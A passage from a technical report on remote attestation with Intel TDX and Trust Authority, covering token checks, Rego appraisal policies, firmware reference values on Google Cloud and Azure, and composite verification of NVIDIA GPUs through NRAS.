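7. Compare the measurements with reference values. Otherwise the operator's own software, in a genuine and fully patched trust domain, could request the key and copy out the decrypted model.

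8. If the company relies on a policy at Trust Authority, look for that policy's ID among the matched ones. By default Intel issues a token even when a policy fails. In the passport model the attester also chooses which policies to name in its request, so a dishonest attester could name a lax policy or none.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system that releases keys in this way. Manifold Labs rents out computers that belong to anonymous providers, so it can't assume that the owners are honest. It gives each provider an encrypted virtual machine and stores the disk key and the machine's expected measurements in a key broker. Early in the startup, before the disk is readable, a small program sends a quote to the key broker. The key broker forwards the quote to Trust Authority and releases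 the disk key only if attestation succeeds and the measurements match, so the disk stays locked if the provider has altered the kernel or the firmware.

The machines then repeat attestation about every 72 minutes, each time with a new nonce. The key broker verifies the signature on Intel's token, compares the measurements and checks a GPU report attached to the quote. Patidar and colleagues, some of whom work at Intel, don't mention a check of the TCB status. A Trust Authority policy might check it. If nothing does, a provider, who has physical control of the machine, could leave it unpatched and still receive work.

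### Tokens for cloud access systems and TLS connections

A company doesn't always have to write its own key broker. Google's Confidential Space lets several organisations combine sensitive data in one workload without showing the data to each other or to Google. It uses Google's verifier by default. Intel said in 2025 that customers in regulated industries such as healthcare and finance needed a verifier that the infrastructure provider didn't run.

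Intel listed the integration as a private preview in April 2025. Google added support to its Confidential Space image on 20 May 2026 (Google Cloud, *Confidential Space release notes*). *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced general availability on 23 June. Trust Authority issues these tokens in OpenID Connect format, a common standard for proving identity online. The access systems of Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services (AWS) can read this format directly, so the customer writes rules about claims instead of building an intermediary.

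Those rules can still omit a necessary check. Intel (2025) documented that, during the preview, Trust Authority issued a token even when the virtual machine's image didn't match Google's reference values. The token showed the mismatch only in the `swname` claim, which contained "GCE" instead of "CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE". A data owner whose rules ignored that claim could have opened its data to an unrecognised image. Intel planned to withhold the token in such cases after the preview.

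Pey, Gazdag and Costa (2025), in *Confidential Space Security Assessment*, found a similar danger that didn't depend on the preview. The consultants, from the security firm NCC Group, spent 34 person-days testing Confidential Space for Google with Intel's verifier in place. They found no major vulnerabilities, but identified one threat that no existing control prevented. Google offers a debug image of Confidential Space that lets an operator log in remotely. If the data owner's AWS rules don't require the value "STABLE" in a claim about the image, the workload can run in the debug image and still receive a usable token. An attacker can then log in, copy the token and use it to reach the data. Google's documentation covers the claim, but the consultants thought some readers wouldn't realise how important it is.

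The same claim name can also have different meanings in different tokens, which can mislead a recipient. In Intel's standard token, `dbgstat` shows whether the TEE is in debug mode. In Confidential Space, according to Google Cloud's release notes, it shows whether the image is a debug or a production version. The difference matters because a genuine trust domain can have debug mode off and still run software that lets an operator log in.

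SecretVM, a hosting service from SCRT Labs, uses the token to protect a whole connection. SCRT Labs' *Verification by Default* (2026) says that each virtual machine supplies an Intel token on request, with the fingerprint of the machine's TLS certificate in the report data. A client compares this fingerprint with the certificate on its own connection. If they match, the client has good reason to think that the connection ends inside the attested machine and not at a proxy in front of it. However, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research in which such bindings failed to prevent diversion to another machine. SCRT Labs also supplies the default appraisal policy, so a client that does not know what the policy requires can conclude from a match only that the machine met SCRT Labs' rules.

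### The CENSUS study, and why to keep the quote

All of these recipients trust Trust Authority to have copied the quote's contents correctly into the token. The Greek security firm CENSUS tested the process on Google Cloud and concluded in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) that recipients should check this too.

The team used an A3 virtual machine with an Intel Sapphire Rapids processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, available through Google's private preview programme. It built a system image from Ubuntu 24.04 and tried to calculate the measurements in advance. The calculated value for the kernel (RTMR1) matched the quote. The team could also reproduce the firmware measurement (MRTD) with a Google tool, though Google doesn't publish the firmware's source code. It rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from source and got the expected hash, but found no official way to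 do the same for the TDX module. A recipient in that position can check the kernel against its own calculation but has to accept the module's hash from a vendor.

CENSUS then verified quotes by two methods. In the first, the client itself fetched the certificates, revocation lists and version data from Intel's PCS, checked the chain of signatures up to Intel's root certificate, and compared the measurements with known values.

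The team built a working client and server around this method. The server put the client's nonce and the hash of its own certificate in the report data, which tied the encrypted connection to the quote. The GPU had to be checked separately before the client uploaded the workload, because Intel's composite attestation didn't work on Google Cloud at the time.

For the second method, the team sent the quote to Trust Authority's European address and received a token. This took far less work, but CENSUS stresses that the client still had to verify the token's signature, match the nonce, and interpret the TCB status and policy results. The team's example request contained the quote but not the data whose hash was in the quote's report data. Trust Authority would have had nothing to compare with the hash, so the client had to make that comparison.

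A recipient's software could also misinterpret `tdx_mrsignerseam`, the claim for the TDX module's signer, which was null in the tokens. Intel told the team to expect this when Intel is the signer, and the same claim is all zeros in Intel's 2026 sample. A recipient shouldn't reject a token because of this, but can't use the claim to confirm who signed the module.

CENSUS's main finding about tokens is that the client must compare them with the original quote. A client that skips this check is trusting Intel's online service rather than the hardware. CENSUS calls this risk "not just theoretical" because its team found a "non-malicious bug" during testing, which it reported to Intel. The study doesn't explain what the bug did, how serious it was or whether Intel fixed it. CENSUS sent a first version to Google and Intel for comment on 16 April 2025, the public version followed on 25 April, and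 no public description of the bug appears to have come out since. The bug supports the general warning that the service can go wrong, but outsiders can't tell whether it could have led a recipient to accept a machine it should have rejected.

To compare the token with the quote, the recipient reads the measurements and report data from the quote and checks that the token contains the same values. If a fault caused Trust Authority to return another machine's results, the values would differ. In the passport model, the workload would have to send the quote along with the token. Intel's sample token includes a `quotehash` field, which might let a recipient match the two more quickly, but Intel doesn't explain in its token reference how the service calculates it.

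Matching values show that Trust Authority copied the quote correctly, but not that the quote was genuine or that the TCB status is right. The recipient still relies on Intel's service for both. To remove that reliance, the recipient would have to verify the quote's signatures and look up the TCB level itself. That is CENSUS's first method, and a recipient that uses it for every request hardly needs the token. Even then, it relies on Intel's certificates, and CENSUS points out that Intel could derive a platform's private certification key and re-sign an altered quote. A recipient with many requests could compare every token with its quote and repeat the full verification on a random sample. The sample would probably reveal a persistent bug in Intel's service, but it could easily miss a single false token.

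## Who decides which measurements are acceptable?

A valid quote proves that a genuine Intel processor measured some software, but someone still has to supply the hashes of the software the customer wants. For a trust domain on Google Cloud, Intel decides which platform versions count as up to date, Google publishes the expected values for the virtual firmware, and the customer supplies the values for its kernel and programs. The customer combines these in an appraisal policy, which Trust Authority applies to the quote.

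### How an appraisal policy works

An appraisal policy is a short program in Rego, a language for writing rules about structured data. Trust Authority gives the program the claims from a quote. Intel calls the policy "matched" if the program returns true and "unmatched" if it returns false.

Intel's *Attestation Policies V2* (2024) permits only a few of Rego's built-in functions, mainly for comparing values, counting, handling sets and calculating dates. A policy therefore can't fetch a reference value from the customer's own server. The customer has to write the value into the policy or use a list that Intel keeps in the service. Since March 2024, Intel has offered customers who don't want to learn Rego a tool that generates a policy from a simpler JSON file.

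Intel supports two versions of the policy format but plans to phase out version 1. A version 1 policy applies to a single kind of TEE. Version 2, which Intel released for general use in September 2024, groups claims by technology, so one policy can cover a trust domain and a GPU together.

Policies can also add claims to the token. Suppose a key management system looks for a claim named `myappname_mrenclave`, but the same value is named `sgx_mrenclave` in Intel's token. In version 1, the customer writes a separate token customization policy that copies the value under the new name, as Intel's *Attestation policies* (2024) explains. In version 2, the customer does this inside the appraisal policy with the keyword `export`, or with `exportOnMatch` if the claim should appear only when the policy matches.

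A policy can also export a fixed value that its author typed in. Intel's signature covers the whole token, including that value, even though nobody has checked the value against the machine. Someone with their own Trust Authority account could write a policy that exports the expected MRTD for any machine. A key server should therefore read measurements from Intel's standard claims, and accept exported ones only if it recognises the policy that produced them.

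Intel lists 16 claims that a policy can read. Three describe the platform's patch level: the TCB status, the TCB date and the security advisories. Five describe an SGX enclave: its hash, signer, product number, security version and debug flag. Eight describe a trust domain: MRTD, the four RTMRs, the debug flag, and the signer and security version of Intel's TDX module. The list omits MRSEAM, the hash of the TDX module, but several of Intel's sample policies compare MRSEAM with an expected value. Either the list or the samples must be wrong, so a customer should test any rule that checks MRSEAM before relying on it.

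A customer can attach policies to an API key or name them in each request, with a limit of ten per request. Attaching them to the key lets the customer change the rules without changing the application. But if a request names any policies, Trust Authority ignores the ones attached to the key, so software that holds the key can avoid a strict policy by naming a lax one.

The key server can check which policy Trust Authority applied. The service hashes each policy when the customer uploads it, and the token includes this hash with the policy's ID. If the key server stores both, it can also detect later edits to the policy. Intel recommends that customers also sign their policies but doesn't require it.

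### One policy and two machines

In the example of the company with the encrypted AI model, the company might accept a machine only if debug mode is off, the firmware is the version it expects, and the platform is reasonably well patched. In version 2, the policy would look like this, with the MRTD value shortened from its full 96 characters:

```
import rego.v1

default match := false

accepted_status := {"UpToDate", "SWHardeningNeeded"}

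match if {
    input.tdx.tdx_is_debuggable == false
    input.tdx.tdx_mrtd == "7c41...e09b"
    accepted_status[input.tdx.attester_tcb_status]
}
```

The result starts as false and becomes true only if all three conditions inside `match` are true. Here are the results for two invented machines:

| | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Debug mode | Off | Off |
| MRTD | 7c41...e09b | b860...13fd |
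| TCB status | SWHardeningNeeded | UpToDate |
| Policy result | Matched | Unmatched |

The first machine passes because the company has decided to accept SWHardeningNeeded, perhaps after hardening its own code. The second machine has a better TCB status but fails because its MRTD differs from the value the policy requires. The policy can't show why it differs. An attacker may have replaced the firmware, or the cloud provider may have installed a routine update.

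Trust Authority issues a token for each machine by default. The first token lists the policy's ID under `policy_ids_matched`, and the second lists it under `policy_ids_unmatched`. If a request names several policies, one token can contain both lists.

In April 2024 Intel added an option called PolicyMustMatch, which is off by default. When a request sets it to true, Trust Authority issues a token only if every specified policy matches, so the second machine would not get one.

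PolicyMustMatch is most useful when the relying party writes the request, as in the background check model. In the passport model, malicious software could leave the option out, so the key server still has to check the token for the policy's ID.

Trust Authority also applies a built-in default policy that customers can't see or change. For SGX and TDX, this policy checks that the chain of trust is unbroken and that the components that produce quotes are current. If a check fails, the service returns an error instead of a token. Both machines in the example could pass this policy, because it doesn't check what a trust domain is running. Intel tells customers never to rely on it alone.

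### Rules for platforms that lack patches

A list of accepted statuses is an imprecise rule, because OutOfDate can mean a week late or two years late. In November 2023 Intel made the TCB date and the security advisories available to policies so that customers could write more precise policies. Intel's example policies set a minimum TCB date, allow a grace period, or check the advisories against a list.

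When Intel discloses a new flaw, an affected machine fails under a list of allowed advisories until someone at the company has reviewed the new advisory and added it, whereas under a list of forbidden advisories it keeps passing until someone notices the new one. The list of allowed advisories is safer but may interrupt the service.

Some of Intel's sample policies contain mistakes, so it's risky to copy them without testing. The explanation of the grace-period policy describes a machine as failing only if it is out of date and its grace period has run out, but a comment in the code describes both tests as compulsory, which would make the grace period pointless. Two other samples could never match. The version 1 sample for TDX requires the status "OK", which isn't among the six statuses that Trust Authority reports, and a version 2 sample puts claim names in quotation marks, so it compares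 the name itself with the expected hash.

A customer would soon notice a policy that rejects every machine but could take much longer to notice one that accepts too many, so the customer should also test each policy on a machine that ought to fail.

### Where the expected firmware value comes from

SGX customers can usually produce their own reference values, because they build the enclave and the cloud provider contributes no code to it. They record the enclave's hash and put the hash in the policy.

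A trust domain on a public cloud starts with the provider's virtual firmware, and MRTD mainly measures that firmware. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains that Intel's certificates verify the hardware but not that the machine is running genuine Google firmware. The customer therefore needs an expected MRTD from another source, and Trust Authority has two features for this.

The first is the claim `cvm_compliance_status`. Trust Authority compares the machine's MRTD with values published by cloud providers such as Google and Microsoft, then reports `gcp_compliant_cvm`, `azure_compliant_cvm` or `not_provided`. Intel doesn't list a separate value for a failed comparison, so a recipient should accept only the value for the cloud it expects. A policy can't read this claim, so the recipient has to check it in the token.

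The second feature, Trust Domain Integrity, is a set of ready-made rules that the customer calls from its own policy. Intel released it for general use in June 2025. The customer supplies at least one acceptable MRTD. The rules return the matching MRTD, if any, and report secure boot as enabled, disabled or unknown. The customer's policy then determines whether those results are acceptable.

The customer also has two ways to check the kernel. With secure boot, the firmware verifies the kernel's signature, so ordinary kernel updates don't require a policy change. But the customer accepts any kernel with an approved signature, which could include an old one with known flaws. With measured boot, the policy lists the hashes of particular kernels. This is stricter, but the customer has to collect each hash itself, because cloud providers don't supply them.

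The source of the expected MRTD depends on the cloud. For Google Cloud, Intel lets customers import the values that Google publishes. For Azure, it tells them to collect values from "known-good" virtual machines with a command-line tool. The customer starts a machine it believes is genuine, records the MRTD and expects the same value from then on. This will reveal later changes, but if someone had already altered the firmware on the first machine, the customer would record the altered firmware's hash as the correct one.

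Intel's definition of `cvm_compliance_status` mentions values published by Microsoft, which is hard to reconcile with these instructions. Whether the definition or the instructions are current, the customer is accepting the firmware that Microsoft delivered. The cloud provider therefore defines what counts as correct virtual firmware, even when Intel checks it.

### How Google publishes its values

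Google signs a document called a launch endorsement for each firmware release. According to Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware*, each endorsement contains a hash of the firmware file, a security version number, and the expected MRTD for each permitted combination of memory size and one startup setting. Google stores the endorsements where anyone can look them up by MRTD.

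A customer can use Google's signed endorsements without Trust Authority. Google provides a tool that reads the MRTD from a quote, downloads the matching endorsement, checks Google's signature on it, and compares the endorsed value with the one in the quote. The customer can run the tool alongside its own check of the quote's signatures, or use it to confirm what Trust Authority reported.

Either way, a match shows that the machine started with firmware that Google endorsed. Malicious firmware would also match if Google signed it, whether by choice or because an intruder had taken over its signing process.

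### Automatic updates

Google can upgrade the firmware whenever a virtual machine resets. If a company's policy lists a single MRTD, the value could stop matching after a server restarts. The key server would then withhold the key, and the model wouldn't run. Since June 2025, Trust Authority has been able to update Google's MRTD values automatically, which prevents this kind of outage.

The disadvantage is that new firmware becomes acceptable before anyone at the company has considered it. A company that keeps its own list finds out about each change and can postpone it. But it can't easily judge the new firmware, because Google doesn't publish the source code. In practice it would probably check Google's signature and add the new value, which gives little extra assurance about what the firmware does.

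The dependence goes further in Google's Confidential Space, where Trust Authority applies a hidden policy with Google's reference values for both the firmware and the operating system image. Intel updates its list of image values when Google changes its images. Google no longer issues the verdict, but it still supplies the values that the verdict depends on, so Intel's claim that using its verifier "removes Google from the trust boundary" is too strong.

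In their security assessment of Confidential Space, Pey and colleagues warn that an insider or a state attacker who gained access to the store of reference values could change them so that Trust Authority accepted altered firmware, which could then give the attacker access to the confidential data. Trust Authority verifies Google's signature on the values, which should stop an outsider from swapping in a false file, but not someone who could get false values signed. The consultants suggested requiring several people to approve every change.

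### What a customer can calculate for itself

A customer depends less on published values if it can work out the measurements independently. CENSUS tried this on Google Cloud, with different results for each register:

| Register | Result | Main obstacle to an independent check |
|---|---|---|
| MRTD | Reproduced with Google's tool | Google doesn't publish the firmware's source code |
| RTMR0 | Not calculated in advance | The value varies with the machine's configuration |
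| RTMR1 | Matched exactly | The customer has to control the whole boot image |
| RTMR2 and RTMR3 | Stayed at zero | Nothing was measured into them |

RTMR1 worked because the team packed the kernel, the initial file system and the boot parameters into a single file. The team chose everything in that file, so it could know what the machine should measure. However, CENSUS describes taking the expected values from the deployed machine's event log. The log and the quote come from the same machine, so a match shows only that they are consistent. The customer also has to compare the log's entries with hashes of the file it built.

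According to CENSUS, the zeros are expected when a machine boots from such a file without a separate bootloader. (CENSUS's text names RTMR2 twice, but presumably means RTMR2 and RTMR3.) Because these registers are zero, they give no evidence about programs loaded later from disk. A customer who wants to verify those programs has to measure them separately or protect the disk another way.

RTMR0 is harder to predict, which CENSUS attributed to events that occur while the system runs. In a Google Cloud forum thread, *Open source OVMF binaries*, a respondent answering for Google explains more specifically that the firmware measures a description of the virtual machine's memory into RTMR0, and that this description differs between machine sizes. A customer could record the value for each size it uses, but it would again be trusting the first machine it measured. The respondent adds that Google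 makes no specific guarantees about the RTMRs yet, so a recorded value might stop matching after an update.

MRTD is easier to calculate but harder to interpret. Anyone can download the firmware file and calculate its MRTD with Google's tool, which proves that the hash belongs to that file. To find out what the file does, the customer would need the source code. *gce-tcb-verifier*, the tool's documentation, explains that Google builds the firmware from its own version of EDK2, an open-source firmware toolkit. So reading the public EDK2 code would not reveal any changes Google had made. CENSUS concludes that customers must either accept the firmware blindly or do a great deal of reverse engineering.

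A user in the forum thread had understood that confidential computing moves trust from the cloud provider to the hardware maker, and pointed out that this doesn't fully happen if customers must trust Google's firmware. The user acknowledged that the firmware is a much smaller thing to trust than the provider's whole system. The respondent said that the signed releases had passed Google's internal approval process and were "not one-offs" that could suggest a targeted attack. That is some reassurance against a single rogue employee, but customers still have to take Google's word about its own firmware.

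A company can avoid the problem if it supplies the whole virtual machine, as Manifold Labs does. Customers of Google's Confidential VMs can't supply their own firmware, because Google manages it for every machine.

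## Who checks the NVIDIA GPU?

NVIDIA checks the GPU in the standard flow. When a customer asks Trust Authority to check a trust domain and a GPU together, Intel checks the processor's evidence and forwards the GPU's evidence to NRAS, NVIDIA's verifier. Intel then copies NVIDIA's results into a token and signs it. The GPU check is therefore independent of the cloud provider but not of NVIDIA.

The company with the encrypted AI model needs both results. Trust Authority can also check only the GPU, but Intel (2026) warns in its GPU attestation guide that this isn't a complete solution. The GPU depends on a trust domain to send it work and to hold the keys for their encrypted connection.

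### What the GPU's evidence contains

A GPU produces a signed attestation report, which serves the same purpose as a quote. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, explains how the signature leads back to NVIDIA. Each GPU derives the key that signs the report from a secret fused into the chip and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware produces a different key. Five certificates connect the key to NVIDIA's root, two supplied by the GPU and three by NVIDIA's driver.

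According to CENSUS, the report contains measurements of the GPU's built-in firmware (the vBIOS), its fuses, and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. The verifier compares these measurements with a Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM), a signed file of expected values. NVIDIA publishes one RIM for each driver version and one for each vBIOS version.

### One request, two verifiers

Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, in *Seamless Attestation of Intel® TDX and NVIDIA H100 TEEs*, set out the design in 2023, a year before Intel released it for general use. They worked at Intel and NVIDIA. Together with Intel's current guide, their account gives the following sequence:

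1. The client in the trust domain requests a signed nonce from Trust Authority.
2. The client collects a TDX quote. It also passes the nonce to the NVIDIA driver, which requests a report from each GPU.
3. The client sends the quote, the GPU reports and the GPU certificates to Trust Authority in one request.
4. Trust Authority checks the quote as usual and forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS.
5. NRAS checks the signatures, fetches the RIMs, and asks another NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. It then compares the measurements with the RIMs.
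6. NRAS returns its results in tokens signed by NVIDIA.
7. Trust Authority verifies the certificate behind NVIDIA's token and places the GPU claims in a section of its own token called `nvgpu`, next to the `tdx` section.

One request can cover up to eight GPUs. A customer with more than eight would need several requests, and the key server would have to combine the results. Intel lists two supported models, the H100 from NVIDIA's Hopper generation and the B200 from the newer Blackwell generation. Intel's Go and C clients also accept the H200 and B100. The C client returns an error if the machine contains any unsupported GPU.

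The request in Intel's documentation covers GPUs but not NVSwitches, the chips that connect GPUs in larger servers. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, NRAS can also check NVSwitches through a separate interface.

NVIDIA can also change what counts as a pass. Until December 2024, NRAS accepted pre-release drivers even though NVIDIA had put the certificates for their reference values on hold. NRAS now rejects these drivers unless the client opts in. A GPU could therefore have started failing without any change to the machine, much as a processor becomes OutOfDate when Intel publishes a new list.

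NVIDIA also collects the IP addresses that requests to the service come from and the certificates that identify each GPU. When Trust Authority forwards the evidence, NVIDIA presumably sees Intel's IP address rather than the customer's, but it can still identify the customer's GPU.

### Can the recipient verify NVIDIA's signature?

The key server receives a token signed by Intel. It can also confirm that NVIDIA produced the GPU results only if Intel passes on enough of NVIDIA's original response.

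NVIDIA returns one overall token and a separate token for each GPU. The overall token contains a hash of each GPU's claims, so its signature protects those claims too. The Entity Attestation Token standard, which both companies use, allows one signed token to contain another with its signature intact. If Intel embedded NVIDIA's tokens this way, the key server could verify NVIDIA's signature for itself.

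In 2023, Yeluri and colleagues promised a composite token with "embedded NVIDIA token(s)", and Intel's 2026 guide also describes the NRAS token as embedded. However, the guide's sample token contains only the NRAS token's decoded claims. It names NRAS as the issuer and includes a digest for each GPU, but it has neither NVIDIA's signature nor the encoded text that NVIDIA signed. The digests can't replace the signature, because anyone who altered the claims could calculate matching digests.

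If real tokens follow the sample, the recipient has to trust that Intel Trust Authority correctly copied what NRAS reported.

The 2023 design also allowed the client to send the GPU evidence directly to NRAS and receive a token signed by NVIDIA, while Trust Authority issues a separate token for the trust domain. Yeluri and colleagues recommended the single request because it is simpler. With two tokens, the key server has to verify two signatures and check that both tokens answer the same request. But neither Intel nor NVIDIA can then alter the other's result. A company that chose Trust Authority to avoid relying on one vendor has good reason to accept the extra work.

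### What happens when NRAS is unavailable

If NRAS is down or too slow, Trust Authority returns an error and issues no token, even if the TDX quote is valid. The company's key server then withholds the decryption key, and the model doesn't run. This is the safe way to fail, but it means an outage at NVIDIA can stop a service that the customer thinks of as running on Intel's verifier. Intel recommends that the client retry, but after a long delay the nonce may have expired, and the client would then need a new one.

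The customer can include an NRAS API key in the `nras_apikey` field of its request, and Trust Authority forwards the key to NVIDIA. The key is optional, but without it NVIDIA doesn't guarantee that NRAS will be available and may limit the number of requests. Intel strongly recommends a key for production, though the key doesn't affect whether a GPU passes.

In June 2026 Intel documented a way to avoid the call to NRAS. Trust Authority can use a local verifier, which is local to Intel's service and not to the customer's machine. The local verifier still needs data from NVIDIA:

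| | Standard flow | Local verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the comparison | NVIDIA, in NRAS | Intel, in Trust Authority |
| Source of the reference values | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Source of certificate status | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Company that made the GPU and certified its keys | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |

The local verifier reduces Trust Authority's dependence on NVIDIA's availability but doesn't end it. Intel could keep copies of the reference values for use during an outage. Certificate status responses are harder to reuse, because NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* includes a check that each response contains the nonce from the verifier's request, and a stored response would contain an old one. Intel notes that the local verifier doesn't yet handle errors the same way as NRAS, so customers should test how their software responds to failures in both.

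The local verifier also only partly reduces the customer's need to trust NVIDIA. Intel runs the comparison instead of NVIDIA, so a fault in NRAS's comparison can't produce a false pass. This gives the customer some independence from the chip maker, which Trust Authority can't offer for Intel's own processors. But if NVIDIA signed reference values for malicious or faulty firmware, Intel's local verifier would accept that firmware just as NRAS would.

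Customers can also run the comparison without Intel. NVIDIA publishes a local verifier as part of its Attestation SDK, and its *GPU Evidence Verification* describes functions for checking evidence either inside the customer's own program or through NRAS. NVIDIA recommends NRAS, its hosted service, in the title of *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. NVIDIA has a case if the alternative is to run the verifier on the machine under test, where an attacker might tamper with it, but the case is much weaker if the customer runs the verifier on its own key server.

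### A token with one failed GPU

NRAS being unavailable is different from NRAS finding a problem. In the second case, Trust Authority can still issue a signed token, and the failure appears in the claims. Intel's guide gives an example with two Blackwell GPUs, in which the claim `x-nvidia-overall-att-result` is false because GPU-1 failed:

| Check or value | GPU-0 | GPU-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Report signature verified | true | true |
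| GPU certificate | valid | valid |
| Nonce matches | true | true |
| Measurements (`measres`) | success | comparison-fail |
| Driver RIM version matches | true | false |
| vBIOS RIM version matches | true | false |
| Driver version | 590.48.01 | 590.48.01 |
| vBIOS version | 97.00.D9.00.35 | 97.00.D9.00.35 |

GPU-1 is a genuine NVIDIA chip that gave a fresh, correctly signed report, but its measurements don't match the reference values. Someone may have altered its firmware, or, as the two version mismatches suggest, the verifier may have compared the GPU with reference files for the wrong versions. The claims aren't enough to determine which happened. Intel suggests that the recipient use the claims for each GPU to decide whether to quarantine it or take it offline.

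The company could catch the failure with this appraisal policy:

```
import rego.v1

default match := false

match if {
    count(input.nvgpu.claim_details) == 2
    input.nvgpu["x-nvidia-overall-att-result"] == true
    every gpu in input.nvgpu.claim_details {
        gpu.measres == "success"
        gpu.dbgstat == "disabled"
    }
}
```

The first condition requires results for exactly two GPUs. A token covers only the GPUs in the request, so without this condition, software could leave out GPU-1 and pass with GPU-0 alone. The second condition fails in Intel's example because the overall result is false. The last part checks each GPU's measurements and debug mode, and GPU-1 fails here too.

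Checking the overall result is essential in several of Intel's sample policies. One also checks that each report has a valid signature, and another checks that each RIM has a valid signature and readable measurements. GPU-1 passes all of those additional checks and would also pass a check of the model and version numbers, which are the same for both GPUs. A customer who copied only the policy's checks on each GPU could therefore release the key to a machine with a failed GPU.

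The wording of the claims can cause a similar mistake. In the current version of NVIDIA's claims, `measres` can be "success" or "fail", but Intel's example contains "comparison-fail", a value from an older version. A policy that rejected only "fail" would accept GPU-1, but requiring "success" avoids this.

The overall result covers only the GPUs. In Intel's main sample of a composite token, this result is true even though the processor's TCB status is OutOfDate, so the company also needs its existing rules for the trust domain.

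Customers with older GPU policies will have to rewrite them. Intel has deprecated the request format for a single GPU, and the new format, which works for one GPU or several, puts the claims in a different place.

### Is the attested GPU attached to the trust domain?

Suppose the server's operator has two GPUs, one genuine and in confidential mode, the other under the operator's control. The operator wants the first to pass attestation while the trust domain sends the decrypted model to the second. The hypervisor assigns devices to virtual machines, so the trust domain can't assume it has the right GPU. *PAL*M* (2026), which proposes a way to attest properties of AI models, treats the connection between the trust domain and the GPU as untrusted by default. The trust domain has to obtain attestation from the GPU before relying on it.

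In the 2023 design, the client uses Intel's nonce for both the quote and the GPU report. This shows that both are fresh and belong to the same request, but not that they came from the same machine, because an operator can pass a nonce to a GPU in another building. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, 2025) describes a related "mix-and-match" attack on a confidential virtual machine and a TPM, in which an attacker combines genuine evidence from different machines. It proposes cross-checking measurements from the two sources, but a TDX quote contains no GPU measurement to compare.

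The NVIDIA driver inside the trust domain provides the stronger link. It exchanges keys with the GPU, and the two then encrypt the data that passes between them. If the driver sets up this encrypted session with the same GPU whose report it collects, the operator can relay the messages to a GPU elsewhere but can't read them, and the model would still reach only the GPU that passed attestation.

This link depends on the driver behaving correctly, but CENSUS points out that the GPU's evidence doesn't cover the driver. The GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, not the driver itself. A malicious driver could interfere with the key exchange while the GPU still produced a valid report. The claim names can be confusing, because the token's "driver RIM" results can all be true even when the driver in the trust domain has been altered.

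The evidence for the driver therefore has to come from the CPU side. CENSUS suggests using two Linux features. IMA measures files as the system uses them, and dm-verity detects changes to a disk by checking it against a single expected hash. If the company puts that hash in the boot parameters, RTMR1 covers it, and the key server can check that the trust domain has the right disk and therefore the right driver. On CENSUS's test machine, a script installed the drivers at first boot, which was too late for the boot measurements to cover them. A company that copied this set-up would need another way to measure the drivers.

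CENSUS linked the two checks manually. After verifying the quote that tied the server's TLS certificate to the trust domain, its client requested the GPU attestation over a connection that used the same certificate. The server confirmed that the GPU was in confidential mode and ready for work, and returned NVIDIA's token. The client could tell that the token came through the attested trust domain, but it relied on the software there for the claim that the GPU was attached to that domain. The software even generated the nonce for the GPU check.

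Manifold Labs binds the evidence more tightly. Patidar and colleagues explain that its virtual machines collect the GPU report first and then embed it in the user data of the TDX quote. Nobody outside the trust domain can replace the GPU report without invalidating the quote. A Trust Authority customer could do something similar by attaching a hash of the GPU report to its quote. But malicious software inside the trust domain could still embed a report from someone else's GPU, so the key server has to check the measurements of that software in either case. (And if someone could forge the quote itself, those measurements would be worthless too.)

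Intel's guide allows the GPU server to be "local or remote", provided that the driver runs on the same server as the GPU, and Intel lists a function in its Go client for collecting evidence from a remote GPU. A remote GPU's driver would be outside the trust domain, so the TDX quote wouldn't cover it. The composite token would then describe two machines, with no measured driver to connect them. Intel's sample token has no claim that distinguishes this arrangement from a GPU attached to the trust domain. To rule out a remote GPU, the company has to know from the measurements which software collected the evidence and how that software finds its GPU.

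### Composite attestation on Google Cloud

CENSUS attributed the failure of composite attestation on Google Cloud in April 2025 to "compatibility issues" and gave no further detail. It also found the platform sensitive to driver versions. NVIDIA's driver 565 crashed the virtual machine's kernel; the deployment guide specified version 550.

The hardware has since moved beyond the private preview that CENSUS used. *Confidential LLM Inference*, a study of performance and cost, reported in September 2025 that both Azure and Google Cloud offered confidential H100s in production. Google Cloud's current documentation, *Confidential VM attestation*, includes instructions for attesting both the GPU and its driver.

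It is less clear whether Intel fixed composite attestation on Google Cloud. Intel's release history lists several additions for Google Cloud in 2025, but none concerns GPUs (Intel, 2025). The 2026 guide says only that GPU attestation works on customers' own hardware and with "certain" cloud providers, which it doesn't name. A company planning to use composite attestation on Google Cloud should test it first, and can fall back on separate tokens from Intel and NVIDIA.

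### A proposed common format for Azure

In the July 2026 draft, Kostal and other engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA propose a standard format for the results of composite attestation on Azure. If different verifiers used the same format, a key server could apply the same rules to all of them, and a company could more easily change verifiers or compare the results of two. The proposal is at an early stage. In May, the IETF's status page listed the previous version as an individual draft without consensus.

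The proposed token has an overall status and separate sections for the TDX platform, the virtual machine's software and each GPU. It can contain a temporary public key that the key server uses to encrypt its secret. It can optionally include the original evidence, which would let the recipient repeat the checks instead of relying on the verifier's summary.

The draft addresses the link between the GPU and the trust domain with a claim called `ear_all_submods_bound`, which is "true", "false" or "unknown" depending on whether the verifier can prove that all the components belong together. This claim is also optional, and the draft doesn't specify how a verifier should determine its value. One verifier could report "true" after checking a nested report, and another after only comparing nonces. This is the draft's most important gap, because its all-or-nothing rule for releasing secrets depends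 on the claim's value.

Another new claim, `ear_nvidia_purpose`, shows why the GPU produced its evidence. A GPU can respond to requests from the data centre's management system as well as from a confidential virtual machine. A key server can check this claim and refuse a result meant for the management system.

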